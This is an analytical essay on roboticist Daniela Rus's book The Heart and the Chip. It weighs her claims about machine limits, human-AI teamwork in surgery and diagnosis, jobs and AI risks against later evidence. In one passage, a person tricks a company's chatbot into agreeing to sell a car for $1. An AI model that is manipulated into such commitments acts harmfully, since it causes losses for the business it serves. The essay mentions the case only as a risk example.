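# Daniela Rus's views on AI and robots in The Heart and the Chip

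## The book and its account of what machines can and cannot do

*The Heart and the Chip: Our Bright Future with Robots* is a popular book about robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Daniela Rus, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it with Gregory Mone, a science writer and former editor at *Popular Science*. W. W. Norton published it in the United States in March 2024, and a paperback followed in 2025. Kirkus Reviews calls it Rus's first book for readers outside universities. Prometheus Root lists its three parts as Dreams, Reality and Responsibility. The title is Rus's shorthand for a partnership. The heart stands for people, who bring judgement, care and creativity, and the chip stands for machines, which bring speed, precision and the capacity to process large amounts of data. Her case for partnership depends on her view that there are things people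 can do that machines cannot.

Rus grew up in Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu. On the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, recorded when the book was new, she recalled that *Lost in Space*, one of the two American programmes she ever saw there, introduced her to robots as companions and protectors. She took her doctorate at Cornell under the computer scientist John Hopcroft, taught at Dartmouth, and is now the first woman to direct MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Gordon and Shipps (2026), in *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*, add that she founded Liquid AI with three former CSAIL colleagues, Ramin Hasani, Alexander Amini and Mathias Lechner, to build AI models for devices with limited hardware. She calls herself a "robot mother", and the science writer Sam Kean, objecting to her optimism in The American Scholar's *Thought Experimenter*,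 wrote that mothers can't always view their offspring objectively. On the limits of machines, however, she seems if anything to have underestimated what they could do, since some of what she thought far off in 2024 has already arrived.

### Tools with a body and a brain

In the book's introduction, which MIT's Sloan School of Management also published as *Robots aren’t magic, but they could give humans ‘superpowers’*, Rus and Mone describe robots as tools that, like hammers, are neither good nor bad. They call the new machines "very advanced hammers" whose value depends on what people choose to do with them. Rus uses the comparison to respond to films in which machines revolt against their makers. It is clear enough as a point about motives, but it fits the workings of a robot less well, because a robot, unlike a hammer, makes decisions. In an August 2024 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are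 Robots About to Level Up?*, Rus defined robots as programmable mechanical devices that can exert forces. She said they take in the world through sensors, reason about that input and reach decisions that have a physical effect.

The book draws on three connected fields. Robotics gives a computing system a body that can move, like a smartphone with wheels, wings or a hand. AI gives machines the ability to reason and decide "in very specific, focused areas". Machine learning searches large amounts of data for patterns and uses them to make predictions with some degree of confidence, so a program trained on millions of pictures of trees can recognise a tree it has never seen. The book's definition of AI implies that narrow AI, which engineers build for one kind of task, is the normal case. General AI, which could do most kinds of intellectual task, does not yet exist.

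Rus explains a robot's limits by dividing it into a body and a brain. The body is the hardware, including the chassis, sensors, motors, batteries and onboard computer. The brain is the software, from low-level controllers up to the AI. Each limits what the robot can do. A box on wheels can't climb stairs, however good its software is. In *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*, their summary of the book, Rus and Mone add that a robot vacuum will not beat anyone at chess and a self-driving car cannot vacuum a carpet. The body also limits the brain, because a small body holds only a small computer.

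Rus learned as a student how little variation such a machine can handle. She told Quanta Magazine that she and some friends at Cornell spent a night programming an industrial arm to cut a soft, round sponge cake for a professor's birthday. The person in charge of the cake brought a hard, square ice-cream cake instead, and the arm flailed until the professor pressed the stop button.

These are engineering limits on particular machines, and a better body or brain moves them. Most of the limits Rus described in 2024 are of this kind, so one can check her claims against the machines of late 2026.

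### Hands

Rus told MIT CSAIL Alliances that it is easier to send a robot to Mars than to get it to clear the dining table after a meal. She said that robotic hands could not exert the range of forces the job needs, robots perceived objects poorly, and researchers lacked the right algorithms for planning and reasoning about contact. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Heart and the Chip* (2024) highlighted a related passage on how roboticists still struggle to develop hand-like sensors.

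The most impressive figure to set against this is the 96% success rate of a humanoid robot that packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz using Google DeepMind's models. Parada reported it in November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which announced a model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a robot called Apollo 2, working at plants in Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put each in its container. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The work was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran.

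On jobs closer to housework, the same model improved quickly from a low base. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that, compared with the earlier model, success rates rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table. A robot that fails with one mug in four is not yet reliable enough for use at home. But only four months earlier, The Next Web, in *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, had judged DeepMind's previous generation slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, based on the company's own figures.

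*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, included a task close to the dining table example. The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano, on an abacus, or at a conveyor where it had to fit a part on to a passing cart. But in 90 episodes of the dish task across the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry episode ended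 with any item in the washing machine.

The dining table example describes robots' abilities in December 2026 fairly well, but part of Rus's explanation for it seems less convincing. In May 2026 she argued, in Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), that physical interaction requires knowledge of forces and torques (twisting forces), which robots can hardly get from watching videos or from a person steering them remotely. Her group therefore fits sensors to people doing kitchen and construction work and records their muscle forces, posture and gaze.

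The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoids used to think much as Rus does. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned from human demonstrations to insert a key and spread peanut butter without force sensing, which both tasks had seemed to need. Rus does allow that visual data may be enough for some tasks and that nobody yet knows which.

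### Eyes

Rus told MIT CSAIL Alliances that the best object recognition systems of 2024 were right about 90% of the time, and that nobody can rely on a self-driving car that errs one time in ten in downtown Boston traffic. She made the same argument to Quanta Magazine, using 92% as an example. When people ask her when their car will drive them to work, she answers "not for a long time", according to the book as Kean quotes it in The American Scholar.

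This arithmetic overstates the risk. A car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, usually through more than one kind of sensor, so its error rate on a single image is not the rate at which it hits things. Rus's interviewer at Quanta, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, had recently crossed San Francisco in a driverless Waymo and was won over by the technology. Rus agreed that such cars can be very effective in the special regions where companies deploy them.

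By May 2026 Rus was emphasizing a different argument, based on what engineers call the long tail, the many rare situations that no designer can list in advance, such as snow, heavy rain and drivers who ignore the rules. She told Automated that this was why Waymo offered no rides in Boston. Meanwhile, driverless trucks from her company Venti Technologies had been working around the clock in the port of Singapore for more than a year. This argument is better than the one from 90% because it explains why robot cars succeed in one place and not in another. It also helps engineers decide what to work on. For example, researchers at MIT have tried mounting radar underneath a car to read the texture of the soil, which can provide landmarks when snow hides the road.

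### Large models on small machines

Rus also doubted that robots could use foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie chatbots. The models needed far more computing power than a drone can carry. They also hallucinate, producing confident falsehoods, while a safety-critical system needs some guarantee that its actions will stay within safe bounds. Finally, they lacked physical common sense. A person fetching a glass of water knows to carry it without spilling, but she said the models had neither that knowledge nor a grasp of the physics behind it.

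The size limit has eased quickly. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its robot model that runs on the robot itself, according to the wiki article *Gemini Robotics*. That does not quite answer Rus's example, since a drone has less room for a computer than a humanoid does. Her own answer was to build smaller models, work that led to Liquid AI. Other engineers keep the model in a data centre and have it send commands over the internet. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT essay from 2026, describes two drawbacks of this approach: long delays between commands, and perhaps less reliability than established robotic systems offer, which matters most where errors can hurt someone. Its author suspects that engineers will overcome both. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised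 a pretrained controller.

The lack of common sense has been harder to fix, though the problem has changed. In October 2026, 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* on RoboColiseum, a test in simulation. Four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but trailed the best of it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a prompt to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. This gap is smaller than the one Rus described in 2024, since the model could use the handles when told to, but did not do so unprompted.

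At a meeting some months before the May 2026 interview, Rus watched a humanoid robot water a plant, slowly but well. She then asked it to water her friend, and it prepared to pour water over the friend's expensive Italian shoes. The incident explains her caution, though one unnamed robot at one demonstration is weak evidence about robots in general, and a more capable language model might have recognised that she was joking. Humanoids are "extraordinarily exciting", she told Automated, and her laboratory keeps several in a mock apartment for students to work with, but they are "not ready for prime time". They are hard to control when they move dynamically, rather than slowly or with only the upper body. A short video of a humanoid is little evidence that it will work reliably across many tasks.

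Rus also distinguished constrained manufacturing settings from places full of people, where she expected robots to take much longer to work. Evidence from the following November fits her view fairly closely, since the humanoid that succeeded 96% of the time was sorting brackets in a factory.

### What machines can ever be

In the introduction, Rus also writes that general AI "remains a distant possibility" and that machines lack wisdom, knowledge and understanding. A learning system may sort medical scans, but it does not grasp what cancer is. Machines can mimic a Picasso, but no "Picassobot" will take up the ideas of its time and start something like cubism. Rus predicts that "there will be no AI Shakespeare or Tolstoy" and that opera, ballet, great poetry and the elegant equation that reduces a law of nature to a few variables "will remain the work of people". Robots also lack an innate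 drive to care, which is what she means when she says they lack heart.

The body-and-brain account does not support most of this. It explains what a machine cannot do until someone improves it. Claiming that a machine will never do something requires a further premise, for instance that great work can only come from a being to whom something matters. Rus seems to believe something like this, but it is a philosophical belief, and thirty years of building robots do not obviously make someone an authority on it.

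"Distant" is the easiest of these claims to check, and it has held up poorly. Rus's illustration was that a program that plays chess like a grandmaster could not steer a car through an intersection or help a robot pick out a coffee cup. In the Artificial Analysis test, a single model had to find a checkmate and play it on the board, pour water through a coffee dripper and walk a robot across a room. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra formatting legal documents, designing a car transmission in three dimensions and using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Such models are poor at housework, but they are not narrow. Rus saw an early sign of this progress in a talk on GPT-4 at MIT a year before the book came out, which she recalled in May 2026 as "absolutely stunning".

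The painting is not evidence against the claim about Picasso, because it copies a reference image, and Rus always accepted that machines can mimic. Readers decide over generations which writing lasts, so nobody can settle the claim about Shakespeare and Tolstoy in 2026.

The elegant equation is harder to rule out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein,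 a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Read strictly, Rus's sentence still holds, because a proof is not a law of nature in a few variables and a human posed the conjecture. Alpöge also says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Claude helped settle a question that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, so it is hard to see what would keep such a system from finding elegant equations, and anyone who still says "never" needs to explain what the obstacle is.

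Whether machines understand anything depends on what "understand" means. If it means using an idea correctly in situations nobody set up in advance, then Claude understands a good deal of number theory, and the robot with the watering can understood very little about guests. If it means some inner grasp of what a tree is, then no performance is evidence for or against it, and the progress of 2026 does not affect Rus's claim. Behavior can't settle whether a machine has the drive to care either, because even if it always acted considerately, Rus could reply that the consideration came from its designers.

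## How people and machines should share work

Rus thinks people and machines should each do the part of a job they do better. Kean, in The American Scholar, quotes the book's slogan for this: "human expertise sets the scenario. Then robotic precision throws the bullseyes". Rus told the Boston Globe that people and machines have different strengths, so they don't need to compete. MIT News quotes her as saying that machines can take on the "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work.

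### Who plans and who cuts

Her clearest example comes from spinal surgery. In an interview with Adams (2024), *Do robots have a bright future in public health?*, Rus described a visit to Brainlab, a German project whose robots help surgeons put screws into the spine. A badly placed screw can damage a nerve. A doctor first takes images of the spine, and a planning algorithm helps work out where the screws should go. The surgeon then corrects the plan, and the robot places the screws while the doctor supervises. The robot moves more precisely than a human hand, and the surgeon makes up for its weaker reasoning.

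This procedure combines two ways of sharing work. The robot places the screws, a separate task that it does better than a person, but in planning, the algorithm and the surgeon work on the same question and the surgeon makes the final decision. Experiments on teams of people and AI support splitting up a job more strongly than having a person check a machine's answer.

Rus would not let a surgical robot decide by itself whether to cut. "I wouldn't yield that level of control to machines," she told Adams. Her laboratory has designed a tiny robot that patients would swallow in a capsule of ice. The robot would unfold in the stomach, and a surgeon would steer it from outside the body with a magnet. But Rus doesn't want a person in charge of every step of every job. During the pandemic, she and the company Ava Robotics built a robot that travelled through the Boston Food Bank on its own and disinfected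 surfaces with ultraviolet light. She would also like hospitals to have self-driving wheelchairs.

Rus seems to divide work between people and machines by how much harm a mistake would do, though she gives no rule for the cases in between. She also doesn't explain why the decision to cut in surgery must stay with a person. If the reason is that surgeons judge better than machines, it applies only while that remains true, but if a person must be accountable for the decision, the reason still applies however accurate machines become.

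### The lymph-node study

The book's main evidence for partnership between people and machines is an experiment on cancer diagnosis. Rus and Mone write that researchers tested how well trained people and purpose-built machines could tell cancerous lymph node cells from healthy ones. The machines had an error rate of 7.5% and the people 3.5%, but together their error rate was 0.5%, which Rus and Mone call an 80% improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

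The introduction does not name the study, but the figures match those in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). Khosla worked at CSAIL, the laboratory Rus directs. The team had entered a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using digital images of whole microscope slides. They cut 270 training slides into millions of small patches and trained a neural network to distinguish tumour from normal tissue. The network's predictions for the patches of a new slide formed a heat map, which a second program used to calculate the probability that the slide contained cancer. The system won the contest, which used 130 test slides. The organisers also had one pathologist examine these slides.

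Each of the three figures is 1 minus the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, not an error rate in the ordinary sense. Turning a system's scores into diagnoses requires a threshold above which a slide counts as cancerous. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of cancers caught against the share of healthy slides flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

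| | Area under the curve | 1 minus the area | "Error rate" in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.925 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Pathologist | 0.9664 | 3.36% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.52% | 0.5% |

The figure means that the pathologist ranked about 3.4% of pairs, each with one cancerous and one healthy slide, in the wrong order. It does not mean that the pathologist misdiagnosed 3.5% of the slides. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, a review that covers the contest, counts 49 test slides with cancer and 80 without, which makes 3,920 pairs. The pathologist got the equivalent of about 132 of them wrong, and the combination about 20. A system could rank every pair correctly and still misdiagnose many patients if someone set its threshold badly. Wang and colleagues themselves call these numbers error rates, so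 the confusion did not start with the book.

The 80% figure is also slightly low. A fall from 3.36% to 0.52% is a reduction of about 85%, as Wang and colleagues report, or 86% using the book's rounded numbers. This is a reduction in error, not an improvement in accuracy. If these were ordinary error rates, accuracy would have risen by three percentage points, from 96.5% to 99.5%.

A bigger problem is that the pathologist and the machine never worked together. The pathologist read the slides independently, and the researchers combined the two sets of predictions. Yet the book describes people who "enlisted the help of the machines", and says that a suspicious pattern prompted the professional to look harder at certain scans. Combining the predictions worked well because the machine's errors were not strongly correlated with the pathologist's, so each could correct some of the other's, which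 is a good reason to want both opinions. But no doctor saw the machine's answer, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would trust it too much, or ignore it when it was right.

The book concludes from the individual scores that "the heart still beats the chip." That conclusion was out of date long before 2024. According to the same review, by the time the contest closed in November 2016, the best algorithm had scored 0.994 on its own, almost the same as Wang and colleagues got by combining machine and pathologist. Pathologists working under time pressure scored 0.810. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the best of 11 such pathologists scored 0.884.

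### When pairing helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In each experiment, researchers tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compares the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

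On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the machine working alone (g = −0.23). If only measured performance mattered, it would have been better, on average, to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The researchers hypothesize, plausibly, that people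 who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

The lymph-node study is one of the favourable cases because its pathologist outperformed its machine. The book presents the result as typical, though it depended partly on that difference.

*AutoAnalysis*, the follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made small checks. As before, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself.

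The newer analysis gives less support to the book's example. When the person is stronger than the AI, beating the better of the two means beating the person, so the 0.46 from 2024 was also a gain over people alone. In the 2026 analysis, teams beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. A good doctor may therefore gain little from working with a weaker machine.

Rus and Mone also imagine every health practitioner having such help, including those in small rural practices. This hope is better founded. A doctor who is worse than the machine at some diagnosis gains the most from using it, even if the pair still does worse than the machine would alone. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, the pair should be compared with the doctor working unaided.

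Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that teams did better, by both measures, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to conclude much from. The newer result is a correlation, and experiments that split up the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, it suggests that in the spinal operation, person and machine work together better when the robot places the screws than when the surgeon edits the algorithm's plan.

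### Mammograms and difficult cases

The best test so far of partnership between doctors and AI in real medicine is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

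Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that an earlier analysis found AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The result for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, is weaker than ecancer's account suggests. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, a 12% lower rate per woman, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to test whether AI-supported screening was meaningfully worse on this measure, and the trial showed that it was not.

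In raw counts, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Two years is too short to tell whether the others were caught usefully early or whether some were so slow that they would never have caused harm.

Even so, the trial is strong evidence for the kind of arrangement Rus favors, and stronger than anything in the lymph-node study, because radiologists actually used the machine's output on real patients. The AI directed their attention as well as giving them a second opinion. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That is true, but the trial could not have supported replacing them whatever it found, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

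Microsoft's researchers did test AI alone, in a study published in Science in October 2026. The company announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a title that suggests a rather different goal from Rus's. Their system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case step by step, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and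 the physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, without MAI-DxO, and the system worked without them. The study therefore shows which diagnoses better in a simulation, but it doesn't directly measure how well they diagnose together. It also leaves out teams of specialists, who might do much better on such cases, and the treatment of actual patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but the researchers will again compare the system's assessments with the physicians' independent ones.

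If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds here, a physician with MAI-DxO would do much better than 36% and somewhat worse than 83%. The physician would benefit, but the result would be a problem for Rus's account of who should do what. In her surgical example, the person supplies the reasoning and the machine supplies the precision, yet diagnosis is reasoning. Her principle that each side should do what it does better could still hold, but it would give the machine more of the thinking than she had in mind.

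### Tasks and jobs

Rus applies the same principle to employment. She told Quanta Magazine that she thinks of robots and AI "as automating tasks rather than professions". In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), she said that machines can take over work with data and predictable physical work, while people will continue to apply expertise, manage others and do physical work that is hard to predict.

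The distinction is useful for a doctor or a lawyer, whose days are a mixture of such things. It is less reassuring for someone whose job is mostly one task. Rus's example for Quanta was a man in a warehouse who spent eight hours a day picking up boxes, scanning them and putting them down somewhere else. She is surely right that this is bad for his body and gives him little joy. But a machine that takes over this task takes over his job, and whether he ends up with better work depends on other things. Rus accepts that such transitions are painful and says that companies should attend to retraining, with people studying throughout their working lives instead of only before them.

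She is more hopeful about the total number of jobs. She points out that nobody in 2000 was talking about the work that smartphones, cloud computing and social media would bring a few years later. According to the book, computers eliminated 3.5 million jobs and created 19 million between 1980 and 2015. Kean repeats these figures in The American Scholar without giving their source. Such numbers are hard to establish because someone has to decide which of the new jobs would not have existed without computers. Even if they are right, they cover a period when computers mostly left expert judgement to people.

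Kean replies, "Perhaps so, but were these good jobs?" He thinks the quality of jobs should count as much as the quantity. Even with a net gain of 15.5 million jobs, many of them could pay poorly, and the people who lost the old jobs could get none of the new ones.

In the 2025 talk Rus added a demographic argument, that "we will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". World population growth, she said, is the slowest since the Industrial Revolution. A shortage of workers would make automation easier to live with. But a smaller population also buys less, and a shortage of nurses doesn't help a laid-off warehouse worker who can't become a nurse. The argument also depends on there being plenty of work that only people can do, which is the point in dispute.

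Her other example in the talk has a similar weakness. When the United States had too few doctors, it created nurse practitioners, who could handle routine health problems without a full medical degree. Rus offers this as a model for AI, which would take care of "clear, well-delineated aspects of our everyday lives". But the United States gave the new job to people, whereas Rus would give it to AI.

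Kean also objects to what people lose when a machine does a task for them. The book describes a smart glove that could help an elderly stroke patient write a birthday card to a grandchild, which Kean thinks is wonderful. It then proposes adapting the glove to guide children's hands as they learn to write, which he calls "dreadful". He argues that muscles and nerves need training and that "failing and flailing are integral parts of learning". For adults, he says, even raking leaves and shovelling snow teach discipline.

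He may be too hard on the glove. Teachers have long guided children's hands, and a glove that gradually did less could work in the same way. Neither he nor Rus offers any evidence from children who have used one. But his objection exposes a gap in her division of labour, because a task that is routine for an expert may be how a beginner becomes an expert. The surgeon in her example can correct the algorithm's plan only because that surgeon was once allowed to learn to make one. The Swedish radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and they had learned to read mammograms before an AI system sorted the easy ones for them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their figures do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the skills people keep. In 2025, Rus listed the "erosion of expertise" among the risks of AI.

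## What could go wrong, and what Rus proposes

Lost expertise is also part of the future Rus fears most. In their summary of the book, Rus and Mone describe three possible futures, two of which begin with engineers carrying on as they do now.

### Three futures

In the first future, engineers keep building better robot bodies and ever larger AI models, and the machines amaze everyone. Some computer scientists think this is the best way forward because "everything is data", so a model that falls short only needs more data. Rus and Mone object that large models are black boxes, meaning that people can see their outputs but nobody can follow how the models produce them. If such a model made a dangerous decision, its builders couldn't explain what had gone wrong. They would be like pilots who fly by instruments without understanding the principles of flight. Still, Rus and Mone grant that these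 computer scientists may be right and that "this could all work out in the end".

In the second future, the believers are wrong. By then the models are everywhere, and people depend on a huge system that nobody understands or knows how to fix when it breaks. They are surrounded by "mountains of discarded technologies and electronic waste". Rus calls this "my nightmare", as opposed to the Hollywood version in which machines become sentient and decide to exterminate us.

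In the third future, robots and AI are smarter tools. They have passed certification, people can explain the tools' decisions, and users know what the tools can and can't do. Rus thinks this future is achievable, though it would take planning.

The first two futures differ only in how they end. In both, engineers build the same models and people come to rely on them in the same way, so nobody chooses between the good ending and the bad one. Rus's example of pilots shows why it is hard to tell in advance which is coming. A pilot who only reads instruments lands as well as one who understands flight until the instruments fail. If the failures that matter are rare, people could not tell from years of good results which future they were in.

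The endings would differ in how often the models fail badly and whether anyone can cope when they do. People can prepare for failures without understanding the models any better, for example by keeping staff who can do the job by hand and by not relying on one model for everything. Rus's own company, Venti, does something like this. She explained in Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026), the transcript of a panel at Davos, that human drivers step in for its driverless port trucks when the weather is bad. Such fallbacks would make the nightmare milder even if large models had to remain black boxes, and they deserve more attention than her three futures give them.

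### Supervillains and unequal benefits

The three futures differ in how well people understand their machines. Rus treats misuse as a separate danger, since criminals can use a well-understood tool just as effectively as anyone else. She told Quanta Magazine that the superpowers machines give people "also empower the supervillains". In a 2026 interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, she described how a supervillain could use Wi-Fi to swap a car's controls, so that a driver who tried to brake would turn right instead. She said researchers have already demonstrated such attacks.

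Most of the examples in Rus's July 2025 talk, which Digital Watch transcribed, involve deception. Automated phishing tools can write thousands of personalised scam messages a minute. In a campaign called Operation Overload, propagandists used free AI tools to make deepfake videos and invent personas that would inflame divisions. Scammers used AI-generated video to pose as a company's chief executive on a live call and persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars.

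She also mentioned someone who tricked a chatbot into selling an expensive car for $1. This example fits less well, because the person didn't need AI to do it. The weak point was the seller's own chatbot, so the case is a small example of her nightmare, a company relying on a system it didn't understand.

Rus gave these dangers more space in her second popular book, which came out five months after the first. Rus and Mone (2024), in *The mind's mirror*, devoted the last of three parts to "Stewardship" and opened it with a chapter called "The dark side of superpowers". In *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*, Michael Groen, a retired Marine Corps general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists deepfakes, biased data, violations of privacy and hacking among the problems the book covers. He found many of its risks "very speculative", or likely to be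 managed well as the industry matured. Groen thought the book exaggerated danger, whereas Kean had thought Rus too blithe about it in her first. Groen doesn't say which risks he meant, but deepfake fraud is not speculative, since a company has already lost millions to it.

In the 2025 talk, Rus sorted risks by when they arrive. Privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks are already here. The medium-term risks, to jobs and expertise, are less certain. The long-term risks she named are large effects on the climate and "loss of human agency".

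She didn't explain that last phrase, which could cover anything from lazy habits to machines in charge. She probably means that people would stop making their own decisions. At an MIT panel in May 2026, she said that "the role of the human as the decider" remains "super important", according to Daniel's *Profound insights on AI, jobs, and changing societies* (2026). The experiments on teams of people and AI suggest why this role could be hard to keep. When the machine's judgment is better than a person's, the person gets better results by deferring to it, so people could lose their agency through a series of sensible choices, possibly quite quickly.

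Rus and Mone also want the benefits of intelligent machines to reach people fairly. One obstacle is price. Rus said at Davos that she could supply a robot that folds laundry and loads a dishwasher, but that it might cost half a million dollars. In her Financial Times article *Rise of the robots*, Rus (2018) had pointed to computers as a hopeful precedent. They were once expensive machines for experts, and within two decades nearly everyone had a smartphone. Robots may get cheaper in the same way. But cheaper robots would mainly help the people who buy them, and wouldn't by themselves give a displaced warehouse worker any share of what the warehouse saves.

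### The broom that kept working

Rus writes in the book that when people ask her when the robots will take over the world, she answers "Never" (quoted by Kean in The American Scholar). Rus (2017) had given her reasons some years earlier in *Remarks about AI*, saying that everyone worries about general AI, but that nobody really knew how to build it and experts thought it was decades away. She had also called fears of an AI apocalypse "hugely inflated" in the Financial Times. She wrote there that AI wouldn't out-think humanity because it lacked social intelligence and couldn't put together unfamiliar combinations of ideas.

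These are reasons to say "not yet", based on what machines could do in 2017 and 2018, and the general models of 2026 have made a good part of them out of date. In her 2018 article, Rus cites her MIT colleague Max Tegmark in support, who compared being for or against AI to being for or against fire. Tegmark has since become a prominent source of warnings about AI. In October 2025, after several Nobel laureates signed a statement on the threat from artificial superintelligence, he explained why he and others wanted urgent action, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He need not have changed his mind, since someone can support AI and still want protection against its dangers.

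Her view that robots are tools is a better argument for "never". A tool has no wishes, so it can't wish to rule anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says natural selection gave some men a craving for power, but an intelligent system need not have one.

The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. In Disney's version, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and falls asleep, and the broom keeps carrying water until the room floods. Rus writes that this is "more of a programming glitch than a real concern". Kean quotes the passage and thinks it misses the point entirely. In her 2025 talk, Rus used the scene as a positive example, without mentioning the flood. She said that AI can now turn a picture into a moving robot, and that a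 person can guide it with sensors that read muscle activity, "just like Mickey did".

The broom had no wishes either, but Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) why the story is still alarming. His first point was that machines act faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has done it. An off switch is then not enough, because someone must also know in time that they need to use it. If the apprentice had to search his master's books for the spell that stops the broom, he might drown before he found it.

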